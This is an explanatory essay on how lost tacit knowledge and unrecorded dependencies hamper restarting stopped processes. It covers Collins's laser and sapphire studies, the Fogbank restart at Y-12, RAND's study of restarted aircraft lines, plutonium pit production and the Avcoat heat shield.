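# Loss of tacit knowledge that made abandoned processes hard to restart

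## What is tacit knowledge, and why do written instructions leave it out?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in their work but have not written down, and perhaps could not. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, is recorded in words, numbers, drawings or code, so anyone can copy it without meeting the person who had it. The difference matters most when work stops. A factory that closes a production line usually keeps the drawings and manuals, but the people who can do the work without retraining retire or take other jobs. If the organisation tries to restart the process years later, it may find that it cannot make the product even with a full set of instructions.

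The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1966), in *The Tacit Dimension*, started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His first example was that most people can recognize a familiar face among thousands but cannot explain how. In an article for *Reviews of Modern Physics*, Polanyi offered a reason. People focus on one thing by relying on many others they are not focusing on, and a detail loses its meaning once they turn their whole attention to it. A typist who starts to watch each finger slows down. Someone writing a manual for their own job has a similar problem, because they have learned not to think about much of what the manual needs.

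Polanyi also had a political use for the idea. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, traces the idea to Polanyi's fear of state control over science. If research depends on knowledge so personal that no state can possess it, then only scientists can manage science. This motive is a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake, though it does not make Polanyi wrong.

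*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes a more practical definition from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who applied the idea to nuclear weapons designers. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" and is therefore hard to pass on by impersonal means. The qualification in brackets matters to a manager who is about to close a production line. The manager can pay people to write down what they have merely left unwritten, but if they cannot put it into words, paying them will produce little more than a longer manual.

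### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Harry Collins, a British sociologist who has studied since the early 1970s how scientists learn from one another, distinguished between these possibilities in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

Relational tacit knowledge, as he calls it, is knowledge that someone could put into words if they made the effort. It stays unsaid because the person is keeping it secret or does not realise that anyone needs to be told. For example, a man who lends a friend his flat might forget to mention that the key only turns if you pull the door towards you.

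Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body has learned. Collins's example is balancing on a bicycle, which riders can do without being able to describe how. Riding in traffic also takes collective tacit knowledge, which people pick up only by living in a group. For example, a rider has to judge whether a driver's pause is an invitation to go, or how close is too close. The rules of a language are also collective tacit knowledge.

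A single job normally involves all three kinds of tacit knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins notes that a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but that judging what counts as an acceptable loaf takes collective knowledge. He thinks that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that nobody can foresee how to spell out collective knowledge. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that people's social capacities for understanding and interpretation can explain the same things without a collective kind of knowledge. The dispute makes rather little difference to a restart, since on either view newcomers have to spend time among people who already know the work.

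### The laboratories that copied a laser

Collins's own evidence began with the TEA laser (short for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure"), which a Canadian defence laboratory he calls Origin announced in early 1970. It was a carbon dioxide laser that ran at ordinary air pressure, when nobody else had got beyond about half that. Its builders had found a way to send electricity across the gas in pulses too short for an arc to form. The laser cost perhaps £500 to £2,000 with its mirrors and instruments, and someone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. Because it was cheap and either worked or did not, neither a lack of money nor an argument about results could easily explain a failure to build one.

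Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser, or were trying to, by the summer of 1971. He interviewed their members and later visited the North American laboratories where the technique had originated. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or a transfer of staff. In four of the twelve links he mapped between laboratories, someone had gone to work at the other laboratory for a time.

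The contact also had to be with someone who had built the laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from somebody who had "all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed. This is probably the most telling detail in the study, because a well-informed go-between should have been able to help if all that was missing was a few facts absent from the journals.

Visits did not guarantee success either. People came home, built a laser that did not work, and went back or telephoned. One British group, outside the sample, made what looked to them like an exact copy of a working device, could not get it to run and gave up. The laboratories they were learning from did not fully understand the laser either. One developer told Collins he had four theories of how it worked, all contradicting each other. One source laboratory handed over equations for the shape of the electrodes and left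 the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that took this seriously found the machining impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

The precision of the electrodes turned out not to matter, but the length of one wire did, and nobody had thought about it. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that a builder working from the circuit diagram, which was correct but didn't show wire lengths, would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. That made the lead to the top electrode too long. A longer lead has more inductance (it resists a sudden change of current more strongly), and the laser needed a very sudden pulse. People who had visited a working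 laboratory copied the awkward metal frame they had seen there, which held the capacitor up near the electrode, so they got the short lead without knowing that they needed it.

Collins acknowledged that seven laboratories were limited evidence. He chose the case as an illustration and called it unusually suitable for his argument because the field was new and the skill was embodied in visible objects. The scientists were also often secretive, answering visitors' questions but volunteering nothing. A member of Origin admitted that authors publish enough to prove they have done something but never enough for others to do it. In the 2021 interview Collins remembered the journals as having "very good information", but in 1974, much closer to the events, he judged the first detailed article insufficient for anyone to build from. The 1974 account seems safer, and it weakens the inference that because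 nobody built a laser from the papers, nobody could have written down how. Collins now says that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational.

Laboratories could also build the laser without help. One in Britain and one in France were at most six months behind Origin with the more advanced version. But all of these groups were copying a laser that was running somewhere else, whereas after a shutdown there may be no working laboratory left to visit.

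### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

A later study shows the same pattern in a case where secrecy was less of an obstacle. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed physicists in Glasgow who wanted to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire's quality factor, or Q, which indicates how long a material rings after it is struck. A group at Moscow State University had been reporting values of up to 400 million for about twenty years, while nobody in the West had got past roughly 50 million. The two teams exchanged week-long visits in 1998 but still failed to reproduce the result. In the summer of 1999 one of the Russians came back to Glasgow, and after another week they measured more than 100 million. A Glasgow physicist then repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present. Collins attributes "at least some" of the delay to missing tacit knowledge,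 and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

The knowledge the visits supplied had stayed out of print, or had been useless in print, for different reasons. Some of it was too mundane to publish. The Russian visitor pumped out the vacuum chamber for half as long as the Glasgow team did, because a trial run did not need the better vacuum, and so he fitted in more runs. Some of it was in a book by the Moscow group, which recommended a film of fat, such as pork fat, where the supporting thread touches the crystal. There are no words for the right amount of pork fat, and the Glasgow team learned to judge it from the band of grease the thread left behind. The book also showed another of the tricks, hanging the crystal from a very short thread, in a drawing that a reader could easily take for a schematic.

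The Glasgow leader thought that the main thing they had learned was patience. The Russian would make tiny changes for days before he believed a poor result. Scientific papers rarely record how many attempts failed before one worked, and Collins suggests that they should. This would also help with a restart, because a team that expects success within a week may take a month of failure as proof that the instructions are wrong.

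### Records, equipment, suppliers and people

A restart needs records, equipment, suppliers and people, and it can fail if any one of them is missing. Only a lack of people has to do with tacit knowledge. Collins makes a similar distinction in the sapphire paper between lacking the right apparatus or specimens and lacking know-how.

To an outsider, missing tacit knowledge is easy to confuse with missing or poor materials. Glasgow had the book, a vacuum chamber and the laser instruments, but used steel piano wire until the Russian brought fine Chinese silk thread, having found that other silks gave worse results. The lack of thread was a supply problem, although it took experience to know which thread to ask for. Between visits, the Glasgow team also spent three weeks on a sapphire crystal that the Russian had left with them. They tried twenty ways of suspending it and never measured a quality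 factor above about 20 million. Anybody watching would have blamed their technique, but when they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had told them.

Know-how can also move from people into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. In its early days, a laboratory needed one particular technician with "golden hands" to make it work; now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. This protects the laboratory well against the technician leaving, but makes it dependent on the machine and on a firm that still makes and repairs it.

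### When there was nothing to pass on

Some restarts fail even though the records are complete, the equipment is sound and the experienced workers have returned. The cause may be an unrecorded dependency, a condition that the process needs but that nobody wrote down and perhaps nobody noticed. It might be the humidity of a particular building or an impurity in a purchased ingredient, as it was with Fogbank, a classified material for American nuclear warheads.

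Dependence on an impurity in a supplied material is different from tacit knowledge, though people often confuse the two. Collins defines tacit knowledge in the sapphire paper as something that can pass between people by personal contact. A skilled worker can teach a way of greasing a thread by doing it while someone watches. But no worker could have taught anyone about an impurity that arrived in the supplier's drum, because it was never part of what the worker did. An apprentice who copied every movement would still not know how to respond when the supplier changed its process.

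The laser's short lead is a borderline case of tacit knowledge. Nobody knew that the length mattered, so nobody could have told a newcomer about it. But the habit of mounting the capacitor high up passed from one laboratory to the next, and the short lead passed with it. Collins calls this "unrecognized knowledge", and it is tacit as long as there is a builder or a working laser to imitate. Once the lasers have been scrapped and the builders have left, only a circuit diagram remains, and no one alive knows that the lead must be short.

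The remedy depends on whether the missing piece is tacit knowledge or an unrecorded dependency. The obvious remedy for lost tacit knowledge is to bring back the former staff, if they are still available and able. This may not help at all with an unrecorded dependency, in which case somebody has to find the missing condition by measurement and experiment.

### Is "tacit" just a name for not knowing what went wrong?

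Loss of tacit knowledge can be an empty explanation. When a team follows the instructions, the product fails and nobody can say why, someone concludes that tacit knowledge has been lost. That claim doesn't explain the failure, because it would fit any other failure equally well. The history of the term gives some grounds for suspicion. Collins had not heard of Polanyi or of tacit knowledge when he wrote up the laser study, and he used the term because a referee told him that this was his subject. In *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism*, Pinch (2013) also raises questions about some of Collins's examples and the conclusions he draws from them.

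Carrigan's main example shows how broadly "tacit" can be used. According to a television interview with the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Iranian centrifuges were flying apart at high speed, and engineers eventually worked out that technicians had assembled them with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced the rotors. Carrigan treats this as missing tacit knowledge, but the remedy, "wear gloves", is easy to write down, and the engineers found it by trial and error without a teacher. If builders elsewhere knew about the gloves and had not mentioned them, this was the shallowest kind of relational knowledge. If they wore gloves for some other reason and kept the rotors clean without intending to, it was closer to an unrecorded dependency.

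Before calling the missing knowledge tacit, an investigator should show that the process failed even with the same records, working equipment and equivalent materials. The investigator should then show that contact with someone who has the knowledge made the process work when more documents had not. The evidence is much stronger if the learner can later do the work alone, somewhere else. The sapphire case meets these tests fairly well. The faulty crystal and the new thread make it harder to interpret, but the Glasgow team also got a high value from an American-grown crystal, and the Stanford measurement took place without the teacher. In the laser study, the failure of the go-betweens is strong evidence of tacit knowledge, but the hosts' secrecy weakens the case.

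After a long shutdown, investigators often cannot compare their results with those of someone who has the tacit knowledge, because no such person is left. They can still look for a physical cause, such as an electrical lead that is too long or an ingredient that has become too pure. Until they find a physical cause or a person with the knowledge, it is more accurate to record the cause as unknown than to attribute the failure to lost tacit knowledge.

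## What happened when the United States tried to make Fogbank again?

Workers at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made the warhead material code-named Fogbank until 1989. By 2000, when the government decided it needed more, Y-12 had dismantled the production building and nearly everyone who knew the work had retired or left. Y-12 did not make good Fogbank again until 2008. The agency in charge denies forgetting anything, although people often say the organisation forgot its own recipe. Even the original workers apparently did not know about the one technical cause that has become public.

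The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear warheads. In 2007 its head, Thomas D'Agostino, told senators that Fogbank was an "interstage material". *FOGBANK* (2008), a post by the weapons analyst Jeffrey Lewis on Arms Control Wonk, collects this and the few other official remarks about it. The chemistry is still secret, which limits who can check the story. Almost all the public evidence comes from NNSA, one of its laboratories, or the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

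### Closing the plant

Accounts differ on when production ended. Y-12 shut the building after finishing the last W76 warhead in 1989, according to *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, an article on the defence news site TWZ. NNSA dates the decision to stop production and dismantle the facility to the early 1990s, after production of the W88 warhead ended, in a list of questions and answers reproduced in full in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). Both dates could be right, since Y-12 may have stopped making Fogbank for the W76 in 1989 and given up the building a few years later.

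NNSA points out that nobody was planning to refurbish the W76 at that time. This changed after the United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992. Designers could no longer explode a new warhead to prove that it worked, so the government chose to keep its existing warheads and replace their parts as they aged. In January 1996 the Department of Energy started a programme to extend their lives by 20 to 30 years. The old designs required old materials, and without tests it was harder to show that a substitute would work.

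The W76 programme began in 2000. The Navy carries the W76 on its submarines' Trident II missiles. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the public version of a classified audit, reports that NNSA ranked Fogbank among its highest risks from the start because the material was hard to make, the agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the staff with production expertise had gone. Y-12 also had to build a new production facility, because nothing remained of the old one except a pilot plant for making small test quantities.

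So about seven years before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA already knew that it was short of records, equipment and people.

### The plan and how it failed

The agency also had a recent warning from the W87, the first warhead to go through the life extension programme. GAO reported in December 2000 that the W87 work had run more than $300 million over budget and about two years late. It attributed part of the trouble to restarting a production complex that had deteriorated, and to problems with safety and technician training. In its own review of the W87, NNSA concluded that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong when resources are limited, and advised demonstrating processes early and often.

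NNSA planned to follow this advice for Fogbank, but it fell short on every part of the plan. The agency intended to open the new facility early enough to relearn the process before full production. During construction, it would practise in the pilot plant and develop a substitute material that was easier to make. A delay to the new facility would matter less if staff had already learned the process in the pilot plant, and if the substitute worked, NNSA would not need Fogbank at all.

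NNSA wanted its first refurbished warhead in September 2007 and thought two years would be enough to test and perfect the process. It scheduled the new facility to start up in March 2005 and planned backwards from that date, with no allowance for delay. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and calibrate the instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety guidelines applied. Late in the project, NNSA told the contractor to follow more conservative rules for nuclear facilities, which required, among other things, installing equipment that could withstand earthquakes and bad weather.

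The manager of the W76 programme could not settle the dispute, because a separate organisation oversaw construction at Y-12. When the March 2005 date slipped, the manager took the matter to NNSA headquarters, which left it unresolved. The facility started up about a year late, which halved the time for relearning the process.

Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years, and GAO thought that its lack of recent experience in managing construction and applying safety guidelines had raised the risk of problems. This was also a loss of know-how, though accounts of the forgotten recipe seldom mention it.

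The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003. It stopped because NNSA had moved its funding to higher-priority programmes, including the W87 and the B61 bomb. In 2004, NNSA expected the new facility to be late, so it paid for more work. The staff learned that certain techniques significantly affected the quality of the product, and they adjusted the process. GAO does not name the techniques, but this is good evidence that some skill had been lost, since the former workers would probably have known which steps needed care. It also suggests that a small team with a few machines could recover part of that skill fairly quickly. GAO concluded that NNSA did less of this work than it had planned and missed chances to learn more before the new facility opened.

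In 2000 NNSA had also considered replacing Fogbank with a cheaper material that was easier to make. It dropped the idea because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again, an assumption that the W87 review called unreliable. Two other arguments against the substitute were better. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs the nuclear components of the W76, could not yet show by computer simulation that the substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank, and the Navy strongly preferred a material that had proved itself in nuclear tests. These were reasons not to put the substitute into a warhead yet, but they did not justify abandoning research on it. NNSA did not return to it until 2007.

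NNSA was refurbishing the B61 bomb in the same years, and it got around a similar problem without restarting production. It had assumed that it could reuse a plastic from the old bombs, but tests showed that the plastic did not work properly under certain conditions. NNSA spent $11 million trying to develop a better one and could not make it. Then the military dropped the requirement that had ruled out the old plastic. NNSA no longer made that plastic either, but it recovered enough from other B61 bombs it was dismantling. The government also cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds. The B61 programme finished on schedule largely because of luck.

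Some Fogbank, too, may have been recovered from old weapons. The head of the company that ran Y-12 said the new facility reprocessed a classified material from old weapons for use in refurbished ones, and Lewis believes the material was Fogbank. NNSA still had to get the new process to work.

### Bad batches and Code Blue

If the facility opened a year late, it opened in about March 2006. Arms Control Wonk reports that workers evacuated it three times that month after alarms went off. The building has alarms to detect acetonitrile, a volatile and flammable solvent.

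In March 2007 NNSA discovered that final batches of Fogbank had problems. At the end of that month D'Agostino told a House subcommittee that "we are not out of the woods yet". He described an external spillway that NNSA had to build in case the cleaning agent caused trouble, and said that in his ideal world he would not have to make the material any more. The problems with the batches were real, but he also had a motive to dwell on the danger and expense, because he was arguing at the time for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design that would not have used Fogbank.

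NNSA responded with an effort called "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the design laboratories and production plants. The agency hoped still to meet the September date, but the effort came too late. It also returned to the substitute it had dropped in 2000, because improved computer models gave more confidence in the analysis. It planned to certify the substitute as a fallback by the end of 2009, although by then it no longer expected to need it.

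In 2009 NNSA announced that Y-12 had been producing Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008. NNSA completed the first refurbished W76 in September 2008, a year late. The Navy had planned to start replacing the old warheads on its submarines in April 2008, but had to postpone this by a year and replace ageing parts in the old warheads in the meantime. In May 2009 a Navy spokesman said that no refurbished warheads had arrived, though NNSA insisted that August that Fogbank was not causing the delay. To make up the lost time, NNSA planned to produce more warheads each year than originally planned, but production officials warned GAO that they might not manage this without extra resources. NNSA delivered the last of the refurbished warheads in 2018.

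In the meantime, a chemical spill in December 2014 had closed the facility and stopped Fogbank production again. Jacobson (2015) reported in *Purification Facility Remains Shutdown After Chemical Spill* that more than three weeks later, an NNSA spokesman could give no date for reopening it. According to TWZ, restarting the facility took months. This time the staff were in place and had a working process, but they apparently had nowhere else to use it.

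### What the delay cost

GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. NNSA spent only $22 million of this on solving the production problems. It spent another $23 million on developing the alternative material and $24 million on keeping Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on standby during fiscal year 2008. The $92 million total given in some accounts includes the $23 million for the alternative material twice.

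The largest cost was at Pantex, although nothing was wrong with that plant. Its technicians had no refurbished warheads to assemble because the Fogbank was not ready. Part of the money went to maintaining their skills in the meantime, to prevent the same kind of loss that had made Fogbank hard to produce again.

The $69 million overrun was about 1 to 3 per cent of the estimated cost of the whole W76 programme. NNSA's estimates of that cost ranged from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion between fiscal years 2004 and 2006, depending on how many warheads it planned to refurbish and which overheads it included. The overrun excludes spending that NNSA had always expected, such as the original budget for the new building and for relearning the process, as well as what the Navy spent on its old warheads while it waited. The full cost of stopping production must therefore have been higher, but GAO gives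 no figure for it.

### The impurity that nobody had recorded

GAO gave no technical cause for the bad batches in its public report. Los Alamos gave one in "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", an article in the second 2009 issue of its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. TWZ quotes and summarises the article. Most of the people who had worked on the original process were no longer available, so the new team reconstructed it from historical records. The team also needed a new facility that met modern health and safety requirements. The new batches were bad because they were purer than the original Fogbank.

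In the old plant, the purification stage left some of a particular impurity in the material, which subtly altered its structure. A later stage of production worked properly only with this altered structure. Nobody had documented this, tested for it or controlled it, and nobody needed to as long as the old purification left enough of the impurity behind. The new purification removed more of it, so the material lacked the structure the later stage needed, and the quality of the final product fell. Purifying the material more thoroughly would have lowered the quality further.

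Investigators found the impurity by tracing the failure back through the process. The team then worked out the concentration the process needed, added the impurity in a separate step and monitored it. According to TWZ, the recertified process dates to 2008.

Better archives would not have helped, because the original staff did not know that the process depended on the impurity. They may have come close to discovering this. According to the Los Alamos account, the new team's failures resembled ones that the original scientists had noted. Perhaps too little of the impurity sometimes got through in the old plant too, and the staff worked around the bad batches without learning the cause.

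Experienced workers could not have told their successors about the impurity, but they might still have helped. Someone who had done the old purification for years could have taught newcomers to do it the same way, and enough of the impurity would have survived without anyone knowing that it mattered. Collins's laser builders got their short lead this way. The old methods may not have been possible, though, in a modern building with modern safety rules. A longer run in the pilot plant might also have exposed the problem, if the plant still purified the material the old way, because the staff could have compared good Fogbank with bad.

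NNSA ended up understanding the new process better than the one it had shut down, which partly supports its claim that today's Fogbank is "as good as, if not better than" the original, a phrase repeated four times in its answers of August 2009. It is less clear what "better" would mean for the material itself. The aim was to match a substance with a record in nuclear tests, and greater purity, an apparent improvement, had just turned out to be a defect. NNSA says that the new Fogbank meets its design requirements, but it cannot test the material in a nuclear explosion, as was possible with the original.

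### Did NNSA lose the knowledge?

GAO wrote that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe or forgotten how to produce Fogbank, and said it had faced the challenges anyone should expect when setting up production of a complex material. It conceded only that the retirement of experienced staff had "further complicated" the task.

The denial covers less than it seems to. A recipe is explicit knowledge, and NNSA may well have kept one, since the new team had a few historical records. But whatever the agency kept was not enough to make usable Fogbank in the new facility. NNSA also accepts that it lost many of its experienced people, which is half of what GAO meant by lost knowledge. Los Alamos, a laboratory that works for NNSA, put "Lost Knowledge" in the title of its own article. GAO and NNSA agree on most of the facts and differ mainly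 over what counts as knowledge.

Another explanation is poor management. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a group that works to reduce nuclear threats, argued in 2009 that the GAO report pointed to "poor planning and managerial incompetence". GAO observed that the facility's one-year delay matched the programme's delay almost exactly. Its nine recommendations to NNSA and the Department of Defense deal with schedules, budgets, military requirements, oversight and coordination between project managers. None calls for NNSA to keep better process records or retain experienced production staff.

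The dates support GAO, although two delays of the same length could be a coincidence. NNSA had allowed two years for relearning the process, and it took roughly that long, from the facility's opening in about March 2006 to the production of good Fogbank by the spring of 2008. If the facility had opened in March 2005 and the work had gone at the same pace, NNSA would have had good Fogbank by the spring of 2007, some months before the deadline. The agency estimated the relearning time rather well but underestimated how long it would take to put up a building and get it ready to run. The comparison is rough because the second year included Code Blue, and without a crisis the staff might have worked more slowly.

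But the two years of relearning were necessary only because the plant had closed and its staff had left. The building was then finished late, which used up the time NNSA had set aside for that work.

The dispute was also partly about whether the United States should build new warheads, so everyone's account of it calls for some care. In its post *Curating the Stockpile*, NukeWatch, a group that favours disarmament, recalls that people had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for the Reliable Replacement Warhead. They had claimed that old designs would become impossible to maintain as materials changed and skilled workers left. NukeWatch took the Los Alamos article as proof of the opposite and concluded that NNSA had only needed to give the restart some emphasis. That understates the difficulty, since NNSA made Fogbank a priority across its laboratories and plants in 2007 and still missed its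 date. But the restart did succeed with hardly any of the original staff, which counts against the claim that the old designs had become impossible to maintain.

GAO has continued to use the case as a warning. At a congressional hearing in March 2020, Allison Bawden, a GAO director, cited Fogbank when she said that future weapons would need newly made explosives, including some that NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993.

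Management probably deserves most of the blame for the year's delay, because NNSA knew the risk and had a reasonable plan but did not carry it out. The only public explanation for the new Fogbank's poor quality is the process's unrecorded dependence on the impurity, which the team found by investigation. The effect of lost skill is harder to measure. It helps explain why NNSA needed two years to relearn the process, and the discoveries in the pilot plant suggest that the former workers had known some useful techniques. But neither GAO nor NNSA describes a former worker coming back and getting the process to run, which would have been much stronger evidence that the missing knowledge was tacit.

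## How have other attempts to restart a stopped process gone?

Fogbank is well known because its restart went wrong. A production line that reopens after a few years and delivers on time rarely attracts an audit or a news story, so any list of famous restarts will contain too many failures. A study that collected restarts regardless of how they went is a better place to start.

When the Cold War ended, the Pentagon expected to close many production lines and wanted to know whether manufacturers could reopen them if a new threat appeared. *Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler, Large and colleagues, 1993), a study from the American research institute RAND, found that manufacturers had restarted aircraft lines faster and with much less labour than when they first started them.

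### The RAND study of restarted aircraft lines

Manufacturers supplied data on eleven programmes. They had stopped and restarted seven of them: the B-1 bomber, the C-5 transport, the U-2R spy plane, the OV-10 observation aircraft, the Jetstar business jet, the LAMPS naval helicopter and the Maverick missile. They had prepared restart proposals for the S-3 submarine hunter, the F-117 and the CH-46 helicopter. They could only describe the tasks of shutting down the line for the Boeing 707.

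In a study by Birkler and colleagues, restarted production lines for major aircraft delivered their first aircraft an average of about three years after the contract. This was roughly a year faster than the original programmes, or one to two years faster according to the study's summary. The slowest components also usually take three years to arrive, so suppliers may have determined the schedule while workers relearned the job. The researchers think the comparison understates the advantage of a restart, because an air force that already flies an aircraft has the mechanics, spare parts and manuals for it.

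Setting up the line again took about 10 per cent of the original one-off labour. The evidence for this figure is weak, because only the C-5 and the S-3 had such data, and the S-3 numbers were forecasts from proposals by Lockheed and its subcontractor LTV. Lockheed had already restarted the C-5 by then and no doubt used that experience in its S-3 proposal, so the two aircraft are hardly independent evidence.

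The evidence on labour per aircraft is better. The first aircraft off a restarted line needed on average 52 per cent of the production labour of the first original aircraft. The ten results ranged from 29 to 82 per cent, and seven of them came from actual restarts. The averages for tooling and engineering labour were lower, at about 40 and 30 per cent, but each was based on three results, two of which came from the S-3 proposals.

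After the restarts, however, the factories improved more slowly. In aircraft manufacturing, the labour per aircraft tends to fall by a constant percentage each time total output doubles. For production labour, this fall averaged 20 per cent in the original runs and 12 per cent after the restarts.

As a rough illustration of these averages, if the first aircraft of a type took 100,000 hours of production labour, the hundredth would take about 23,000. If the line then closed and reopened, the next aircraft would take about 52,000 hours, and the factory would have to build roughly 90 before it got back to 23,000. A restart therefore takes less labour than a new programme but more than uninterrupted production, so quoting only one of these comparisons can make the same restart look like a success or a failure.

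Birkler and colleagues compared 37 pairs of learning curves, and in every pair the restart began with less labour than the original and improved more slowly. The pairs came from fewer than 37 restarts, because one programme could supply several pairs, one for each type of labour. They also left out the one restart that didn't fit this pattern, the B-1, which needed more tooling labour than the original. The exclusion was reasonable, because Rockwell had never reached full production before the government cancelled the first version.

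Aircraft production lines have reopened after breaks of one year to about two decades. A longer break did not mean more labour per aircraft, but it did seem to raise the one-off costs.

### How far can the RAND results be trusted?

The study measured labour but not materials, on which the manufacturers had little data. Its figures would therefore understate the cost of a restart that struggled to replace its suppliers. The study estimated that materials made up only about 20 per cent of the cost of a typical airframe, but manufacturers who subcontracted heavily said they bought 60 to 80 per cent of a modern weapon system from suppliers.

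This sample is biased toward successful restarts, the opposite of the bias created by famous failures, because governments pay for a restart when they expect it to work. A production line that looks too expensive to reopen, as the F-22 fighter's did, stays closed and so is never counted as a failed restart.

Birkler and colleagues also warned that all their cases came from an industry with plenty of trained workers. The original manufacturer was still in business and had often continued related work. Lockheed, for example, kept making spare parts and providing maintenance for the C-5 and S-3 after their production lines closed. If a whole industry declined and a generation of skilled workers dispersed, they thought, a restart might be much harder than their figures indicated. They named shipbuilding as one such industry, and Britain's experience a few years later tested their warning.

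The study's evidence on ammunition, which the US Army often stops making and starts again, is less encouraging. In 1992 the Army's munitions command listed the usual problems for the researchers. Nobody remained who had run the line for a 16-inch projectile last produced in the 1950s. Other lines needed new staff, who had to get security clearances and intensive training. But most of the problems were unrelated to skill. Suppliers had gone out of business, idle machines broke down when staff switched them on, and the Army sometimes had to move an entire line to a site with more space around it to meet new safety rules.

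The Army also complained about out-of-date technical data. During the original production run, staff might have changed the process by getting a waiver instead of formally revising the design. The change might then never have reached the official drawings, which were all that the people who reopened the line had. This is an ordinary way for a process to come to depend on something unrecorded.

### Plutonium pits after Rocky Flats

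The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the plutonium cores, or pits, in today's American nuclear warheads between 1952 and 1989, when it shut down after a raid by the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency. An unusually large amount of its paperwork survived. *Raiders of the lost archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of reports, laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical illustrations that sat almost forgotten in a Denver vault. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which is now responsible for making pits, scanned some of the reports around 2000 and began to move and digitise the whole collection in 2019. A year later, its staff could quickly call up about a quarter of the technical reports on a computer.

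The archive has already offset some of the cost of this effort. The government was planning a $2.5 million set of tests when former Rocky Flats employees at Los Alamos remembered that the plant had done the experiments years before. Staff found 29 useful documents within 20 minutes, but the search depended on those employees' memories. Los Alamos is building a searchable index, which should help after they retire.

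Nobody at the laboratory claims that the records are enough. Bob Putnam, who directed pit manufacturing there from 2006 to 2011, compared the job to recreating the Sistine Chapel from Leonardo's drawings. Many experienced staff were retiring, and their replacements had made few or no pits. This admission carries some weight because Coggeshall was writing for the laboratory's own magazine, which had good reason to praise the archive.

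The restart of pit production is running very late. The plan is to produce 80 pits a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at the Savannah River Site, according to GAO's *NNSA Does Not Have a Comprehensive Schedule or Cost Estimate* (2023). Defense Daily reported at the time that NNSA expected to reach that rate in about 2036, six years after the legal deadline. The law also set targets for Los Alamos of at least 10 pits in fiscal year 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether the laboratory had met them, an NNSA spokesman said the answer was classified. In April 2026 the energy secretary told a House subcommittee that Los Alamos had "just begun" production (Salem, *EnergySec*, 2026).

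GAO's latest findings concern planning and construction. As of April 2026, GAO was still waiting for a full cost estimate for pit production that met its standards. NNSA also still lacked the integrated master schedule for plutonium work that GAO requested in 2020, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026). SRS Watch (2026), a group that monitors the Savannah River Site, citing GAO's February audit, reports that the start of operations there has slipped to 2035.

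That audit, GAO's *Assessments of NNSA Major Projects* (2026), covers 28 large construction projects with a combined cost of more than $30 billion. Cost and schedule overruns had grown since 2023. Twelve projects did not yet have an approved budget and schedule, and eight of these were on hold, changing their designs or dealing with design problems. These figures cover NNSA's construction generally, not just the projects for pits.

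Most of the visible delay in making plutonium pits again comes from the lack of a factory. The Los Alamos half of the plan depends on five large construction projects, and the Savannah River half on one very large one. Pits would be late even if everyone from Rocky Flats had stayed. But auditors can measure construction delays much more easily than staff inexperience, and the number of pits that fail inspection is secret, so the public evidence probably understates how much lost skill has contributed.

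### The Avcoat heat shield

Avcoat is the resin that protected the Apollo capsules during re-entry. It carries off heat as it chars and wears away. About four decades after Apollo, NASA chose it again for the Orion spacecraft. Textron, which had bought the company that made the Apollo shields, took on the first Orion heat shield.

NASA and its contractors chose to start with the Apollo heat shield design and process for Orion. *Orion Heat Shield Manufacturing Producibility Improvements for the EM-1 Flight Test Program* describes this as the low-risk choice for the first test flight. Technicians attached a honeycomb to the shield and filled its 330,000 cells one at a time with what an engineer quoted in Air & Space's *NASA's Orion Heat Shield* called "a high-pressure caulk gun". They then X-rayed every cell, according to a NASA account from during the work. People had to relearn the process,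 but they learned it well enough that the shield flew in December 2014 and came back in good condition.

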